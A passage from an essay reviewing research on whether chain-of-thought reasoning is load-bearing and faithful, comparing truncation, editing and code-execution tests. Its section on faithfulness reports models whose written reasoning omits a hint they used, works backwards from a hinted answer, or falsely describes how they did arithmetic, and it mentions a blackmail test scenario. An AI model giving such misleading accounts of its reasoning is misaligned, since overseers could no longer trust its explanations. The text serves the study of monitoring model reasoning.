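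But the model could keep reasoning for as long as necessary in each continuation. A model that reliably solves a problem from scratch would therefore pass this test at the earliest cut, even if the reasoning before the cut had done nothing useful. The test measures how reliably the model solves the problem more than when it settles on an answer.

Wang and Zhu also made the models answer immediately at each cut, which is a better test. At 10% of the text, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode had a recoverable answer for 70% of the problems but gave the right answer to only 34% when it had to answer immediately. One problem asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4, continuing to −100. The model answered 50 instead of −50, though all eight of its free continuations were correct. Wang and Zhu describe such a model as knowing an answer it can't yet say, but in many of these cases it may not have finished working the answer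 out.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used stricter methods to compare reasoning on MMLU, which mostly needs recall, and on the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond. They made DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B answer before they had finished reasoning, and trained a small classifier to predict each model's final answer from its internal states. They also used a separate model to judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On MMLU, the forced answers and the classifier were accurate almost from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA Diamond, both began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

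On GPQA Diamond, R1's text and internal states progressed at almost exactly the same rate, while GPT-OSS still showed a noticeable gap between them. Stopping once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. A good part of the reasoning on easy recall questions can therefore be cut. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject, because GPQA Diamond is both harder and more dependent on multi-step reasoning.

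### Editing the text

Jia and Mu (2026) compared task types most directly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, made one step of its reasoning wrong, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were then wrong.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
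| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

GSM8K has one of the largest CoT gains of any benchmark, yet Gemma almost always recovered from a mistake there. After the mistake, the model still had the question and could write the rest of the solution, including a corrected version of the bad step. The test therefore shows that no single step was indispensable, but not that Gemma could have done without the text. Jia and Mu go too far when they call the reasoning on such easy tasks decorative.

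The kind of mistake also differed between the benchmarks. Jia and Mu changed numbers and operations on GSM8K, but on the other two they inserted claims such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer. In further tests to separate the effects of benchmark and mistake type, only 6.5% of answers became wrong when they inserted false claims on GSM8K, compared with 64.5% when they changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic. Dependence on the text can therefore be very low or very high even within arithmetic.

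Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to difficulty and hardly any to the kind of mistake. But they measure difficulty by ranking the task sets, so they can't separate it from other differences between the tasks. The variation within MMLU is better evidence because its questions share a format. Error rates there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". When a model's own answer is uncertain, it may simply accept a confident false statement, which is different from reasoning step by step.

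The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that 24% of the answers had gone wrong, compared with 44% by the automatic scoring. The order of the three benchmarks stayed the same. All three models are small, and the one trained to reason followed mistakes much less often.

Editing a chain of thought can also measure copying instead of reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small Qwen2.5 model received reasoning about 150 commonsense questions with a conflicting wrong answer inserted. The model gave that wrong answer 76% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 10%. An experiment that corrupts a chain's stated answer may therefore find that the model depends strongly on the chain, even if the model ignores all the steps before that answer.

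Deleting single sentences has the opposite weakness, because good reasoning often repeats itself. Suppose a chain for the bakery problem says "93 + 39 = 132" and then "200 − 132 + 6 = 74". Deleting the first sentence wouldn't change the answer, because the second still contains 132. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran this test on 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on GSM8K, chain-of-thought raised accuracy by 55 points, even though deleting any one sentence changed the answer only 4% of the time.

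Two of Basu and Chakraborty's other results probably arose because the models failed to give a readable answer. They report that o4-mini reasons most genuinely, because deleting one sentence of its reasoning changed its verdict on a film review 88% of the time. But when given only one sentence of its reasoning, it reached the original verdict in just 1.6% of cases, whereas guessing between positive and negative would match it about half the time. Kimi K2.5's 0% to 3% accuracy when answering directly on the same task is just as implausible.

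*Thought Branches* (2025) compares mathematics with a scenario in which a model decides whether to blackmail someone. Sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted had stronger immediate effects in mathematics. They also had less effect than alternatives the model produced, so an edit may have a weak effect because the sentence is unlike what the model would write. It is therefore risky to treat a weak effect as proof that the text is unimportant.

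### Whether the text tells the truth about the computation

None of these edits can establish faithfulness, because a model can rely on a false account. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation must include every factor that was important in causing the answer and correctly describe how those factors led to it, but it doesn't have to list every operation in the network. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes a similar idea, that information should go from the prompt to the reasoning and then to the answer, without bypassing the reasoning.

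Researchers can expose such shortcuts with hints. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, researchers put an answer in the prompt. When the models adopted that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In another experiment, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its derivation included the value 0.8, and an analysis of the network showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get that value.

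In the best-known example, researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found one process that estimated the size of the answer and others that worked out the sum more precisely, partly from memorised patterns. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the 1. The model gave this false description after answering, so the example shows that a model can describe its own arithmetic wrongly. A chain in which the model writes out each digit and carry as it works might still be accurate.

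Checking whether a solution is valid doesn't establish whether it is faithful or whether it helped the model reach its answer. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, when the model trained on correct solutions answered the hardest problems correctly, its steps still contained errors 31.6% of the time. More than half of these flawed solutions had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities somewhere. The team notes that this doesn't measure faithfulness, because they didn't compare the steps with what the network computed.

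### The case for prose as a substitute interpreter

These tests make it possible to examine an argument that much of the evidence on code seems to support. It has three premises:

1. The gain from chain-of-thought is concentrated in symbolic tasks.
2. On those tasks, the gain comes from execution.
3. Interpreters execute better than models do.

The conclusion is that reasoning in prose is load-bearing mainly as a substitute for an interpreter.

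The first premise fairly describes average gains in 2024, though thinking mode has since brought large gains in judging difficult chat. But an average gain is the share of questions that go from wrong to right with the added text minus the share that go from right to wrong. On sums of two facts, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy by only about 3 points, but about 9% of the questions went from wrong to right, so about 6% must have gone from right to wrong. LogiQA's one-point gain could be the net result of changes at least as large. Some of these changes are noise, and only repeated runs would show which questions the text reliably helps.

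Reasoning text can affect a model's answers even when the gain in accuracy is near zero. If the text corrects 10% of the answers to commonsense questions and makes another 10% wrong, it has changed at least 20% of the answers without changing accuracy. A method that could tell the corrected answers from the spoiled ones would make the text valuable.

Zhu and colleagues' bare numbers strongly support the second premise where the procedure is fixed, but support it less where the model has to find a procedure. Codex did much worse on GSM8K when it had to write its program as a single expression, so writing in stages probably helped it plan. *Thought Anchors*, an earlier study that Basu and Chakraborty describe, ran a model 100 times from different points in its reasoning and found that sentences about planning and backtracking were especially important.

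Prose can also help a model recall a fact, which is neither planning nor execution. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of a model that may fail to say at once where Oasis played its first show but succeed after writing about the band's early days in Manchester. An interpreter has nothing to execute in this case. A search engine could supply the fact, but the model would then be looking it up instead of recalling it.

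The third premise is the safest, because running the programs in Python gave the right answer far more often than having models trace them. But it applies only once the model has translated the problem correctly, and translation was the main obstacle on FOLIO.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need qualifying. A model without an interpreter still needs the steps that an interpreter could replace, and its answer may depend on every digit in them. Whether "mainly" is accurate also depends on which tasks people count. The argument works well for long arithmetic and for tracking many changes of state, but it doesn't cover choosing a method, recalling facts, or judging what a question means. Benchmarks with short, standard problems give these little weight.

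### What a reader can check in code

Moving the calculation into code makes part of the reasoning much easier to inspect. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier method, Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a program that is then run to solve it, and calls the result faithful by construction. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) explains that the solving stage can then show the steps it took. Because the program produces the answer, the listed operations are the ones that ran.

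Code also allows an exact test of whether the answer depends on a given step. In the bakery program, changing `returned` from 6 to 10 raises the answer from 74 to 78, and deleting a line shows at once whether the result depends on it. Testing the same edits in a chain of thought would take many runs, and the conclusion would still be uncertain.

But the guarantee covers only what happens after the model has written the program. Suppose the bakery question came with a false hint that the answer is 62. A model could work backwards from the hint and write this line:

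```python
answer = baked - sold - returned
```

Python would compute 62, and the record of the calculation would be complete and accurate. A reader could see the wrong sign but not the reason for it. The model might have followed the hint or misread the sentence about the returned loaves. A comment above the line could offer a reason, but Python doesn't check comments. Lanham and colleagues similarly warn that methods of this kind may still suffer from reasoning written to fit a conclusion.

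To find out why the model chose that program, someone would have to change the question. If the model writes `+ returned` once the hint is removed, the hint probably caused the original choice. Researchers run the same kind of experiment on reasoning in prose, and it is still needed when the code is available.
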